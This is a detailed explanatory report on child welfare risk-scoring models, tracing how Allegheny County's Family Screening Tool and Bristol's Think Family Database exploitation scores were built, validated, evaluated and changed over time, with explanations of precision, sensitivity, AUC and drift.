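# Child welfare risk models: how they moved from validation to routine use

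## What the models predict and how a score enters a decision

Child welfare risk models are statistical programs that score children by their likelihood of a later event, most often removal from home into foster care. Child protection agencies in the United States and England have used them since 2016, mainly to help staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The models use records that public bodies already hold, including past contacts with child protection, time in jail, mental health treatment and details from birth certificates. Agencies hope the models will help them make more consistent decisions and miss fewer children at risk. Critics say public records describe poor families in far more detail than rich ones, so a score may partly measure how often a family has used public services.

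Agencies scored families before these programs existed. About two thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that workers fill in by hand, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) in Pennsylvania. In the newer models, software fills in the answers from linked databases. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), a study of what parents and social workers consider fair, this stops scores from varying with each worker's judgment of a family, but a systematic error can go unnoticed for a long time. Most algorithms in the field are also designed to predict risk. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues reviewed 50 publications on US child welfare and found that 28 predicted future maltreatment.

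### From the phone call to the court

A referral is a report to a child protection agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Staff either screen it in, sending it for investigation (or, in some places, for an "alternative response"), or screen it out and close it. They screen out calls that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures. The commentary also reports that US agencies received about 4.4 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1%. For the same year, the University of New Hampshire's *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (2026) gives an estimated 532,228 substantiated reports, 3% fewer than the year before, and Child Trends (2026) counts 167,730 children who entered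 foster care.

The best-documented scoring program is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, the county surrounding Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles a report; two of the three authors helped build the tool. When a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour makes a report, state staff sort it into one of two legal categories. Allegations of abuse, as state law defines it, are investigated whatever the score. Everything else, mostly neglect, goes to a county call screener, who recommends whether to investigate. This second category made up 85% of the 93,650 referrals in the study.

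The screener gathers details from the caller, reads the family's history in the county's linked database, and then runs the tool. A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. Screening a referral typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. If the supervisor screens it in, an investigator from a different office visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. The investigator and a supervisor may then open a case, which can lead to monitoring, services or, often as a last resort, a removal that only a court can order. Between 2010 and 2019 the county investigated 44.4% of neglect-type referrals, and in 5.4% of all such referrals at least one child left home within three months.

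In this design the score appears only at screening, and investigators, caseworkers and courts do not see it. Allegheny County also has a separate model, Hello Baby, which scores newborns so that the county can offer their families help before anyone has made a referral. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares the two programs, notes that Hello Baby can be useful with only moderate accuracy. If it picks out the wrong family, that family is offered help it did not need, whereas the same mistake at screening leads to an unnecessary investigation.

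In England, local councils run children's social care, and agencies share information about children through multi-agency safeguarding hubs. The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) credits these hubs with keeping vulnerable children from being overlooked. A council may use a risk score when agencies share this information or at a later stage.

### Building the score

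Nobody has a full record of which children came to harm, so developers choose a proxy outcome to predict, meaning a recorded event that stands in for harm. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the Allegheny model, which predicts a court-ordered removal within two years of the referral. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that outcome partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same thing.

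Removal has some merit as a stand-in for harm. A judge orders it, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers, so Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) treats it as reasonably independent of the agency. But a removal is also something the child protection system does, and it can result from unequal treatment of families as well as from danger. *AI Mismatches* observes that screeners usually ask whether the child is safe now, which is a different question from whether the child will be removed. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the developers trained the model on removals.

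For the 2019 version, the developers took 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral made between April 2010 and July 2014, and attached 451 predictors to each. They built the model on the 45,801 records in which the child's case was investigated, because only in those could they observe what happened after an investigation. They fitted it on 70% of these records and held back 30% for testing, keeping all the children on a referral in the same group so that the test did not reuse families from the training data.

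They settled on LASSO regression, which gives each fact a weight and sets the weights of the least useful facts to zero, leaving 126. To score a child, the software multiplies each remaining fact's value by its weight and adds up the results. The facts include the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail over three years, the mother's age at the birth, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. Race is not one of them, although several correlate with race.

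The total means little by itself, so the developers ranked the children by predicted chance of removal and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, a 19 in the next 5%, and so on down to 1. The score shows rank and should not be read as a probability. In the test data, for example, around 55% of the referrals on which a child scored 20 led to a placement within two years. When a referral names several children, the screener sees only the highest score among them. Some families get no score because the county has no information on them beyond details such as age and address. In April 2017, this was the case for about one referral in ten.

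Last, a cut-off determines which scores are flagged. Under the 2019 rules, a score above 17 on a referral with a child of 16 or younger triggered a "high-risk protocol". The screener saw that label instead of the number, and the software set the decision to screen in by default. A supervisor who disagreed had to override the default and write down why. The top 15% of children score above 17, but about 24% of referrals did, because one high-scoring child is enough to put a referral above the cut-off.

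### How accurate is a flag?

In a hypothetical example, an agency scores 10,000 referred children and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Over the next two years, courts remove 500 of the 10,000 children from their homes, including 200 who were flagged.

| Invented example | Later removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
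| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all the children who have the outcome, here removal (500 in 10,000, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged children who have it (200 in 1,000, or 20%). A worker who assumes that every flagged child will be removed is therefore wrong four times in five, though a flagged child is still six times as likely to be removed as an unflagged one (20% against 3.3%). Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flagged (200 in 500, or 40%), so the model misses the other 300.

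Accuracy, the share of all children the model classified correctly, would be a poor guide here because the model scores 89%, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

Precision depends on the base rate, so figures from different settings are hard to compare. The real Allegheny flag looks much better than the invented one, but its developers tested it only on investigated referrals, where removal is far more common. In their table of results for the 2019 version, 47.6% of flagged referrals led to a placement within two years (their text puts it at around 43%), and the flag caught 53.7% of all referrals that led to one. The published figures imply a base rate of about 21%. If the base rate were 5%, a flag equally good at telling children with the outcome from those without it would have a precision of about 15%, because there would be many more children without the outcome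 to flag by mistake.

Developers usually cite another figure first, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model ranks a random child with the outcome above a random child without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2019 Allegheny model had an AUC of 0.76, so in about three pairs out of four the case that ended in placement had the higher score. Because the AUC compares pairs, it does not depend on how rare the outcome is or where the agency sets its cut-off. A model can therefore have a respectable AUC even if most of the children it flags do not go on to have the outcome.

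### Three questions for a test

A good AUC shows only that a model's scores match past outcomes. Agencies call this test validation, and it is comparatively easy because the outcomes have already happened. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can itself change the chance of a later removal. When staff screen out a referral, nobody learns what an investigation would have led to. More records of the same sort would not solve either problem. The Allegheny developers could test their model only on the 56% of records that had gone to investigation, but screeners use it on the rest as well.

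Testing whether the score also matches harm that somebody else recorded takes data from outside child protection. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's referrals to the records of the Pittsburgh children's hospital that most local children use, and checked whether high-scoring children had more injuries there. They repeated the comparison for cancer as a placebo, because a score that was as closely associated with cancer as with injury would be measuring something other than maltreatment. Agreement with hospital records is better evidence of danger than agreement with removals, because the county does not write the hospital records. However, the hospital records are not fully independent of the referrals, because medical staff made 9.3% of the neglect-type referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, and two of the four hospital comparisons counted injuries whether they came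 before or after the referral.

Neither comparison involves workers, so a model could do well on both and still change nothing, because screeners ignore it or because it only confirms what they already knew. Finding out whether seeing the score improves workers' decisions requires an impact evaluation, which compares decisions made with and without it. The strongest design is a controlled trial, in which workers use the tool for one group of cases and not for another. The usual fallback is to compare the periods before and after launch. UK government guidance recommends that councils test the tool on historic data, then pilot it on live cases, then interview the people using it, and judge its effect on outcomes only after a period of operation. It also recommends setting the criteria for success before the evaluation starts; an agency that sets them afterwards can nearly always find something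 that improved.

### Drift

An agency may have good answers to all three questions when a tool goes live and lack them five years later. Drift is a growing gap between how an agency uses a tool and the use that the evidence supports. (Statisticians use "data drift" more narrowly, to mean a change in the incoming data.) Drift in the broader sense takes four forms, and an agency needs different evidence to rule out each one.

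A model may change after it is tested. Allegheny County replaced its first version in November 2018, updated the replacement in January 2019 when the available data changed, and had a third version running by July 2019. The independent impact evaluation, finished in March 2019, covered referrals up to May 2018, so it measured a version that the county had already retired. The county has also changed its cut-offs. In 2019 its low-risk label, which recommends screening out, applied to referrals that scored below 11 and in which every child was at least 12 years old. By April 2024 it applied to referrals that scored up to 12 and in which every child was at least seven. A new version may well be an improvement, but showing that the tool in use has been tested requires a dated log of versions and cut-offs, and test results for the current combination.

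A model's inputs can change while the model stays the same. In Allegheny County, the definitions and categories for behavioural health diagnoses changed, so the live data no longer meant what the training data had meant. Analysts had to spot this by hand because the original design had no automatic alert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) documents a more basic fault, in which some live database queries wrongly returned zeros and screeners saw incorrect scores, though often only slightly so. Tests on past records are poorly suited to catching this, since researchers work with finished files and a screener works with whatever staff have entered so far. An agency can check for both problems by regularly comparing each live input with the training data, and by recalculating old scores to see whether they match what the screener saw.

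Agencies may want to use a score in ways that have not been tested. In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services thought that too many high-risk cases were still being missed after screening, and it listed other possible uses for the score. Managers could use it to set response times and staffing for investigations or to pick cases for quality review. It could also be shown to investigative supervisors or replace the state's required risk assessment. The impact evaluation had not tested any of these uses. Five years later the department reported that investigators and caseworkers still never saw the score, so the list shows only that the department was interested in wider use. Records of who opened a score, and at what stage of a case, would show whether an agency had kept to the tested use. Any new use needs its own evaluation, as does a model that one county borrows from another.

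Finally, an agency can stop checking its tool, or never properly start. In late 2017 Allegheny's screeners, short of staff and facing more calls, began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some referrals they had judged not serious scored as high risk a week or two later. The county had no monitoring to catch this and wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all"; it has since begun tracking how long each referral waits for a score. Under UK government guidance, councils should keep assessing data quality after launch, and refresh or retire a tool whose data have gone out of date. Evidence of continued checking consists mostly of dated monitoring reports that continue past the pilot, the name of someone with authority to switch the tool off, and a record of what that person did when a check failed.

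## Allegheny County: the record from tender to daily use

### The tender and the reason for it

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool began in 2014, when the county's Department of Human Services asked for bids to build predictive tools. The department wanted to make better use of the data warehouse it had kept since 1998, which held records on the people who used its services. Fifteen teams replied. The county chose one led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, whose members included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The county and the team spent some months considering where prediction might help, and in mid-2015 they settled on the child protection hotline. They also decided to score children when somebody reported a concern instead of at birth.

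The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the first version of the tool cost $1,185,424. About a third of the money paid for two outside evaluations, one of how staff responded to the tool and one of its effects. The county invited bids for both in December 2015, eight months before launch, so it planned from the start to test the tool in use.

The county justified the project with an analysis of past decisions. According to an older county web page, screeners were closing 27% of the highest-risk cases without an investigation while investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Risk here means the model's score, so these figures count disagreements between screeners and the model, which are mistakes only if the model was right. The county had some evidence that it often was. Among the highest-scoring children, nine in ten of those screened out were referred again within two years,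 and half of those screened in went into foster care.

Other published versions of the two figures are quite different. A table in the developers' own report, which the county reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), shows that screeners closed 25% of the top group and investigated 24% of the bottom one. If that is right, screeners were already investigating the top group three times as often as the bottom, and were sorting referrals much better than the 48% suggests. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, applied a newer version of the model to neglect-type referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 and got 49% and 31%. The three sources use different cut-offs, years and mixtures of referrals,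 which probably explains much of the difference. In all three, screeners closed at least a quarter of high-scoring referrals, so that part of the county's case looks well supported. The complaint about needless investigations of low-risk families is much less certain, since it depends on who counts as low-risk.

Before launch, the county held three meetings about the project for outside partners and funders and three open meetings. It invited more than 30 groups to the open meetings, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, which published a critical audit of the tool in 2023. Participants discussed whether the model should use race. The county agreed to include race only if it made the predictions substantially better. It did not, so the developers left it out. This narrowed the racial gap in the scores but did not close it. Black children made up 51% of the highest score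 category and 19% of the lowest, compared with 56% and 15% if the model had used race.

### The ethical review

The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social welfare scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Their analysis and the county's reply appear in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, subject to a number of recommendations. They also saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

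Their main argument is that a model should be judged against screeners working without one. Both will wrongly flag some families and miss some children in danger, but the county has to decide about each referral somehow, so the question is which method makes fewer and less harmful mistakes. I find this principle hard to fault, but the verdict then depends on facts about the old practice, and the county's own documents give different figures for it.

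Dare and Gambrill found race a harder issue. They compared the tool with predictive policing, where officers stop young Black men more often and so record more offences, and the model uses those records to recommend more stops. They thought child protection was different because a high score leads to help and to an investigation that can correct a mistaken score, whereas a police stop is punitive. This is the weakest step in the review, because a family can experience an investigation as a punishment even if it corrects the score. The developers themselves wrote that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families". If the tool flags Black families disproportionately for reasons unrelated to danger, they also bear more of those effects.

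In its reply, the county called the two reviewers an independent team, and it still cites their approval. But the developers' report names both among the researchers whose joint bid won the contract. Their part in the bid does not make their reasoning wrong, and they attached conditions to their approval, including training against confirmation bias, continued monitoring, and a warning that the county must not treat the tool as a way to cut staff.

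The county accepted most of the recommendations. It limited access to the score, gave staff three hours of training built around the review, and promised to re-examine the model within a year. Dare and Gambrill had also asked for protocols on the use of information about relatives and other adults who were not the main focus of a call. The county replied briskly that consent and privacy were not areas of concern, because the tool used only records that screeners could already open. This answer is somewhat awkward, since the county wanted the tool precisely because screeners did not have time to make sense of all those records. A program that processes everything about everyone named in a call changes what the county knows in practice, even if it changes nothing in law.

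### Version 1

The tool went live on 1 August 2016 with two models. One estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again if it did not. Screeners saw only the higher of the two results. The developers had tried more than 800 variables and kept 112, drawn from child protection, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and public benefit records and from neighbourhood poverty figures.

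Referrals that scored high enough on the foster care model were labelled "mandatory screen-in". The developers set the cut-off to flag as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died through abuse or neglect, because those cases mattered most to the county's leaders. The label covered 24% of referrals and 60 of the 123 children who had died or nearly died. Most of these incidents, however, happened before the referral or close to it. The incident came more than 50 days after the referral in only 18 referrals, and the developers acknowledged that they used the cases as a marker of high-risk families, not as incidents the tool could have prevented.

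The "mandatory" label never forced an investigation. A supervisor could override it, and the county recorded and reviewed the overrides. While version 1 was in use, staff sent only 61% of "mandatory" referrals for investigation. The county nonetheless told the public on its older web page that the allegations in such calls "must be investigated".

The developers reexamined the model in January 2017, as the county had promised. They refitted it on newer data, found no improvement, and left the weights unchanged. They also found that a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, seemed to do much better, and they recommended adding a second flag based on it. The county did not include that flag in version 2. The developers later discovered that they had split some siblings between the training and test data, which made version 1's results look better than they were.

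### Version 2 and what followed

Version 2 replaced version 1 on 29 November 2018, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince; the county usually gives the date as December. Besides the custody disputes mentioned earlier, the developers had three reasons for dropping the model that predicted another report. Its scores added no information about children's hospital injuries beyond what the foster care scores provided. Reporting is also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, so Vaithianathan and colleagues expected a model trained on reports to carry that imbalance into its scores. Finally, screeners had noticed that calls with high scores from this model often did not seem to need an investigation.

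The developers also changed their method. In version 1 they had chosen variables by testing each for statistical significance, using cut-offs they admitted were rather arbitrary. They then switched to LASSO, which made such cut-offs unnecessary.

Most of the changes to the data were repairs. The developers removed most of the mental health data because the diagnosis categories had changed, and all the public benefit data because it no longer matched the records used to build version 1. They added birth records, which had only recently become available. They also added the type of allegation, which they had left out of version 1 because they thought a screener could judge the call and the model could not. Screeners asked for it, and the county agreed because it "increased their confidence in the score". That may be a sensible reason to change a tool that people have to work with, but it is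 unrelated to accuracy.

The county made the rules attached to the scores somewhat stricter. Besides the high-risk default, it added a low-risk label with a default to close the referral. It deliberately kept this label narrow, covering only 4% of referrals. The low-risk default was weaker than the high-risk one because a screener could depart from it without a supervisor's approval, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023).

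In April 2019 the county wrote that it had chosen these defaults, which it called "nudges," because it worried that the score would have too much power over decisions. In the same passage it regretted that the nudges had increased agreement with the model only slightly, and said it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. The county believed supervisors resisted because many of the flagged children were older, with long histories in the system, and the latest allegation did not feel to staff like abuse or neglect.

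Six months later, on 26 October 2019, the county changed which children the low-risk label covered. The wider rule in force by April 2024 probably dates from then. Supervisors were also following the high-risk label more often by that time. In the period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, which began the next day, the county investigated 82% of the neglect-type cases with that label. The comparison with the earlier 61% is rough, because the evaluators counted children and the county counted referrals, and because in July 2019 the county had begun fully investigating most new reports about families with open cases. Even so, the term "mandatory", which was inaccurate for the first version, would have been more accurate for this one.

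The third version is harder to trace. Allegheny County Department of Human Services uses the label "V3" for scores from July 2019 onwards, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treat everything after November 2018 as successive forms of the LASSO tool. The developers' two method reports, from 2017 and April 2019, both predate V3. Even for version 2, the written rules differ slightly. In the method report, the high-risk label applies if there is a child aged 16 or younger, but in the county's FAQ, updated the same month, the child must be younger than 16.

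### Which version each study tested

In October 2018, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) expected the impact evaluation of the original model by the end of the year. The county launched version 2 about six weeks later, without waiting for the evaluation. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) is dated 20 March 2019 and became public on 1 May, when the county issued the press release *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (Allegheny County, 2019).

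The county has said that findings from the impact evaluation contributed to version 2. This is possible despite the dates, because the evaluators circulated drafts to reviewers before they finished. But the reasons the county gave at the time for changing the model were unstable data, the weak link between repeat reports and serious harm, and the better performance of LASSO, none of which was a finding of the evaluation. The early results may have encouraged the county to go ahead, but I can see little sign of them in the design. An earlier process evaluation by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates had at least reported screeners' complaints while version 1 was still running.

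The table sets the versions against the studies.

| Version and live dates | Study | What it covers | Public from | In use by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: August 2016 to November 2018 | Developers' first method report, with the ethical review | Records from 2010 to 2014 | Spring 2017 | Version 1 |
| 1 | Hornby Zeller process evaluation | Staff interviews and surveys, July 2016 to February 2017 | January 2018 | Version 1 |
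| 1 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, impact evaluation | Referrals from December 2016 to May 2018 | May 2019 (dated March 2019) | Version 2 |
| 2: November 2018 to mid-2019 | Vaithianathan and colleagues, second method report | Records from 2010 to 2014 | April 2019 | Version 2 |
| 3: from July 2019 | Rittenhouse and colleagues | Includes scores from July 2019 to December 2020 | Draft in 2023, final paper in 2026 | Version 3 or later |
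| 3 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, phase 2 | October 2019 to March 2021 | May 2024 (dated March 2023) | Version 3 or later |

The clearest case of drift in the Allegheny record is the use of the tool before its effects had been evaluated. The county used it on live referrals for the first two years without a published impact evaluation, and the first evaluation to appear covered a model that had already been retired. Neither of the commissioned evaluations covers version 2 as first launched, because the second starts only after the changes of October 2019. For about eleven months, screeners therefore used a model and defaults that the developers had tested on old records, but whose effect on decisions the county's evaluators never measured.

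Some of the delay was hard to avoid. An evaluator needs a year or more of referrals and then time to see what happens to the children, so a county that improves its model every two years will always be reading about the previous one. The second evaluation also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effects of other policy changes. These reasons don't explain why the finished report took so long to publish. The evaluators dated their report March 2023, the county dated its own summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), September 2023, and both went online in May 2024. The results were broadly favourable, so the county had no obvious motive to withhold them, but the public waited 14 months for a finished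 report about a tool in daily use.

### From hotline calls to newborns

In 2020, the county began scoring children at birth through its Hello Baby programme, although the team had decided against scoring at birth in 2015. The programme has a gentler purpose than the hotline tool, but it reopens the timing issues covered in the ethical review.

Dare and Gambrill had relied heavily on the tool being used only after a phone call about a child. People whose records feed a model seldom agree to that use, and often cannot refuse to supply the records. A call, they argued, gives the county at least some reason to look further and limits how many families' records anyone opens. It also means the tool only does faster what a diligent screener was already entitled to do. None of this holds when a model is run at a child's birth, and they saw "no independent reason" in that case to set aside the usual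 assumptions about consent.

Their approval of the hotline tool therefore does not extend to Hello Baby, and scoring newborns needs a separate justification. The best one is that a wrong score leads only to an unneeded offer of help. This is true only if a family can refuse the offer without penalty. If a call screener ever learned of a refusal or saw the newborn's score, the county would have searched the family's records without a hotline call, and the family would then face the consequences of one.

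### Press reports and federal scrutiny

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks published an early criticism of the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), after the county had invited her into the agency. The county then published a list of what it considered her errors. In spring 2022 the Associated Press ran an article on the tool and racial disparity that drew on work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The county responded on 9 May, and on 24 May the researchers disputed the article's description of their findings.

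In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department's civil rights lawyers were looking into the tool, following concerns that it could discriminate against parents with disabilities. Earlier debate about the tool had been almost entirely about race, and the county's public record contains little about disability.

The available record makes the concern about disability reasonable, at least for version 1. That model gave weight to whether people named in a referral received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that goes mainly to disabled people, and to several kinds of mental health and drug treatment. The developers dropped the benefit data and most of the diagnoses from version 2, saying the data had become unreliable. They did not mention disability. They kept whether each person had ever received mental health care and how long ago. In April 2019 they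 wrote that they were working to bring back more of the mental health data. Someone weighing a disability complaint would need to know whether version 3 included it, but the county published both method reports before that version existed.

### The tool in 2026

The county kept using the tool despite the scrutiny. In late October 2026 it still described the tool on its web page as supporting call screeners and supervisors, and said it had advised other places that were considering such models. The page's section on evaluations describes the 2018 process evaluation and the 2019 impact evaluation, both of version 1, which the county had retired almost eight years before.

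Besides the gap between versions and studies, the record clearly shows drift in the inputs to version 1, which changed over time and were sometimes faulty. The county openly reported these problems and removed the unstable data. It was also building software to warn analysts when an input shifted.

There is less evidence that the score is used in other decisions, though Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince record one extension that seems at odds with the county's assurance that investigators never see it. In 2018 the county gave access to its field screeners, the staff who visit some homes before anyone decides whether to investigate. A year later it was still writing that only call screeners and their supervisors could see the score, "with no exceptions". Field screening is still part of screening, but it means that staff can know a family's score when they visit. This would matter more if the same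 people then investigated those families. Under a "one caseworker" rule that the county adopted in 2016, a worker who screened in a referral kept the case. If that rule applied to field screeners, some investigators did know the score, and the county would need to correct its claim that investigations are an independent check on it.

The county still checks the tool, though less than it once did. It has paid for two impact evaluations and shared its data with outside researchers, including some whose findings it disliked. But neither evaluation follows families beyond March 2021, and hotline staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. In April 2024 the county said it planned to study the tool's effect on child safety, give screeners feedback on their overrides, and add a training module for new staff on how the tool works. Screeners had by then used the tool for nearly eight years.

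## Bristol and other English councils: what the records show

English councils have left far fewer records than Allegheny County. Bristol City Council scored children for their risk of exploitation for several years, stopped in 2023, and seems to have kept no record of why. Most of what outsiders know about how the scoring ended comes from journalists, above all Wilding and Burgess, who investigated it for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED. Their 2026 article, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, draws on hundreds of pages that public bodies released in response to records requests.

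### Why Bristol built the Think Family Database

The UK government launched the Troubled Families programme in 2011 to help families with problems such as unemployment, crime and poor school attendance. It paid councils to act early, and councils began linking records across departments to meet its requirements.

Councils' ordinary budgets were shrinking at the same time. Early help is support for families whose problems are not yet serious enough for a social worker. Budgets for it fell by more than 40% between 2010 and 2018, according to National Audit Office figures quoted by Wandsworth Borough Council, and seven councils cut early help altogether. Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol, had also lost money, and an official report had criticised it for not following procedures that protect victims of domestic abuse. The force's head of performance later said that the force believed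 predictive analytics was the solution.

Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent, was then running the council's team for children and families. He argued that a school might know that a child's absences were rising and the police might know that the child had just witnessed domestic abuse, but that neither fact alone would prompt anyone to act. In 2015 a small group of council and police staff, called Insight Bristol, moved into a police station to combine such records.

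Bristol's Think Family Database went live in 2016. *Data Scores as Governance*, a 2018 study by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, reports from interviews with the people who ran it that it held 35 sets of records on about 54,000 families, covering school attendance, housing, benefits, social care, policing and more. The council still gives a figure of about 55,000 families, while *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, published by the local newspaper The Bristol Cable as its part of the 2026 investigation, puts the number at around 475,000 current and former residents. The two figures probably count different things.

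Insight Bristol did not ask these people for consent. It relied on "legal gateways", the laws that let public bodies share personal data when they need it for a duty such as protecting children. Davies defended this by saying that the authorities have to keep the records anyway, so asking for consent would mislead people about their choices. The council later put an opt-out in its tax letters. In 2021 officials from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reviewed the project and responded to this kind of argument by writing that "legality is not the same as legitimacy."

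### The sexual exploitation score

In March 2016 Bristol's safeguarding board published a review of Operation Brooke, a police investigation into the sexual exploitation of children in which thirteen offenders received sentences totalling 116 years. The board criticised the local agencies for a "fragmented and reactive response". Insight Bristol set out to find victims earlier and explained its method in an application for the Goldstein Awards, a policing prize (Insight Bristol, 2019).

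The team first needed a group of known victims to train a model. Prosecuted cases were too few and often too old, so the team chose children to whom Barnardo's, a children's charity, had assigned a specialist worker. It used each child's records as they stood on the day the worker started, because the worker's help would lower the risk and obscure the pattern. It then looked for what the children and their families had in common at that point, such as going missing, absence or exclusion from school, homelessness, domestic abuse, mental health problems and contact with social care. The dataset held more than ninety indicators for each person. The software scored every child in the database by similarity to the Barnardo's group. Police analysts had their own points system for known warning signs, and each child received the higher of the two scores.

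A later version also included data on the people a child knew. Police records rarely show whether two people are friends, so the model treated them as linked if they shared at least three events, such as the same crime, intelligence report or missing person report. Links to risky people raised the score. The model used only negative facts, so nothing lowered the score. It could not distinguish a child who skipped school but had a supportive grandmother and a football club from one who skipped school and had neither. The team left that judgement to the child's worker.

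The training group was a proxy for victims, much as removal was a proxy in Allegheny. It consisted of children whom adults had noticed, referred and accepted for help, so the model learned the characteristics of victims who had been noticed. This fits Davies's later recollection that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers, and that the output mostly "told you what you already knew".

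Insight Bristol's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The team reported that 69% of the people the model identified belonged to the Barnardo's group (precision) and that the model found 94% of the group (sensitivity), but it measured both on the children it had used to train the model. It described the other 31% of the people identified as having a risk nobody had spotted before. By that standard the model could hardly be wrong, because a child who resembled the victims counted as a success whether or not anyone had harmed the child. To avoid missing anyone, the team also added everyone the police had already flagged, so part of the list repeated what the police knew.

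Later figures were higher but no easier to interpret. In September 2020 the council rated the model's precision and recall (sensitivity) as "Very Strong", according to IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales. In 2021 the council put precision at about 80%, with about 450 children flagged. Hurfurt calculated in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, written for the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that around 90 of these children might have been wrongly flagged. Insight Bristol had treated extra flagged children like these as newly discovered victims. The team did not report following the extra children to see what happened to them, which would have been necessary to decide between the two readings.

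The inquiry noted that What Works for Children's Social Care had found weak results for models in four other areas. It concluded that predictive analytics might be a useful supplement but should not be a principal tool.

### The criminal exploitation score

Accounts of the second score conflict. Wilding and Burgess give a start date of 2019, citing the council, and write that the score used data from many public agencies, including data on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. The Bristol Cable also lists these inputs and describes them as markers of poverty.

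Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling*, an undated guide for residents, describes the criminal exploitation score as a sum of known risk factors in police data, such as drugs intelligence that mentions the young person. The council says it did not use predictive analytics for this score because it had no "clearly defined group" of known victims from which a model could learn.

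Hurfurt's 2021 account supports the council. He wrote that predictive analytics was used only in the sexual exploitation model and a third model, which predicts which teenagers will end up out of education and work. The score may have changed between versions, or the journalists may have seen a list of everything in the database rather than the data used for this score. Checking the code would settle this, but nobody can find it.

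A score that adds up police risk factors has no training data, so there is no outcome to test it against. Its weights are the opinions of whoever chose them. It also counts police attention as risk, so children whom officers stop or name more often will score higher.

### Who saw the scores

In 2018 about 450 frontline workers could open the system and about 150 did so regularly. They saw a score from 0 to 100 with a paragraph explaining it. Operation Topaz, the police team for child sexual exploitation, received a fuller version from the summer of 2018. The database also sent the team a weekly list of children at heightened risk. Officers compared this with their own markers and drew up a list of victims to share with other agencies every four weeks. In June 2020 more than 1,000 children across the force's area were on the heightened-risk list.

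It is less clear whether schools saw the risk scores. The Bristol Cable reports that safeguarding leads in schools could see them through an app, and Insight Bristol wrote in 2019 that it was working towards this. However, the council's guide for residents names only its own safeguarding staff and the police as recipients of the two exploitation scores. According to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding*, the app launched in 2023, the year the scores ended, so most schools beyond the four in the earlier pilot would have had little time to see them.

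By 2019 Insight Bristol had also ranked the city's schools by several kinds of vulnerability, including their pupils' total sexual exploitation risk. The council's early help service used the ranking to allocate social care resources to schools, and Insight Bristol was considering the same approach for police community support officers. The sexual exploitation score was designed to find individual victims, and nobody had tested it for distributing staff.

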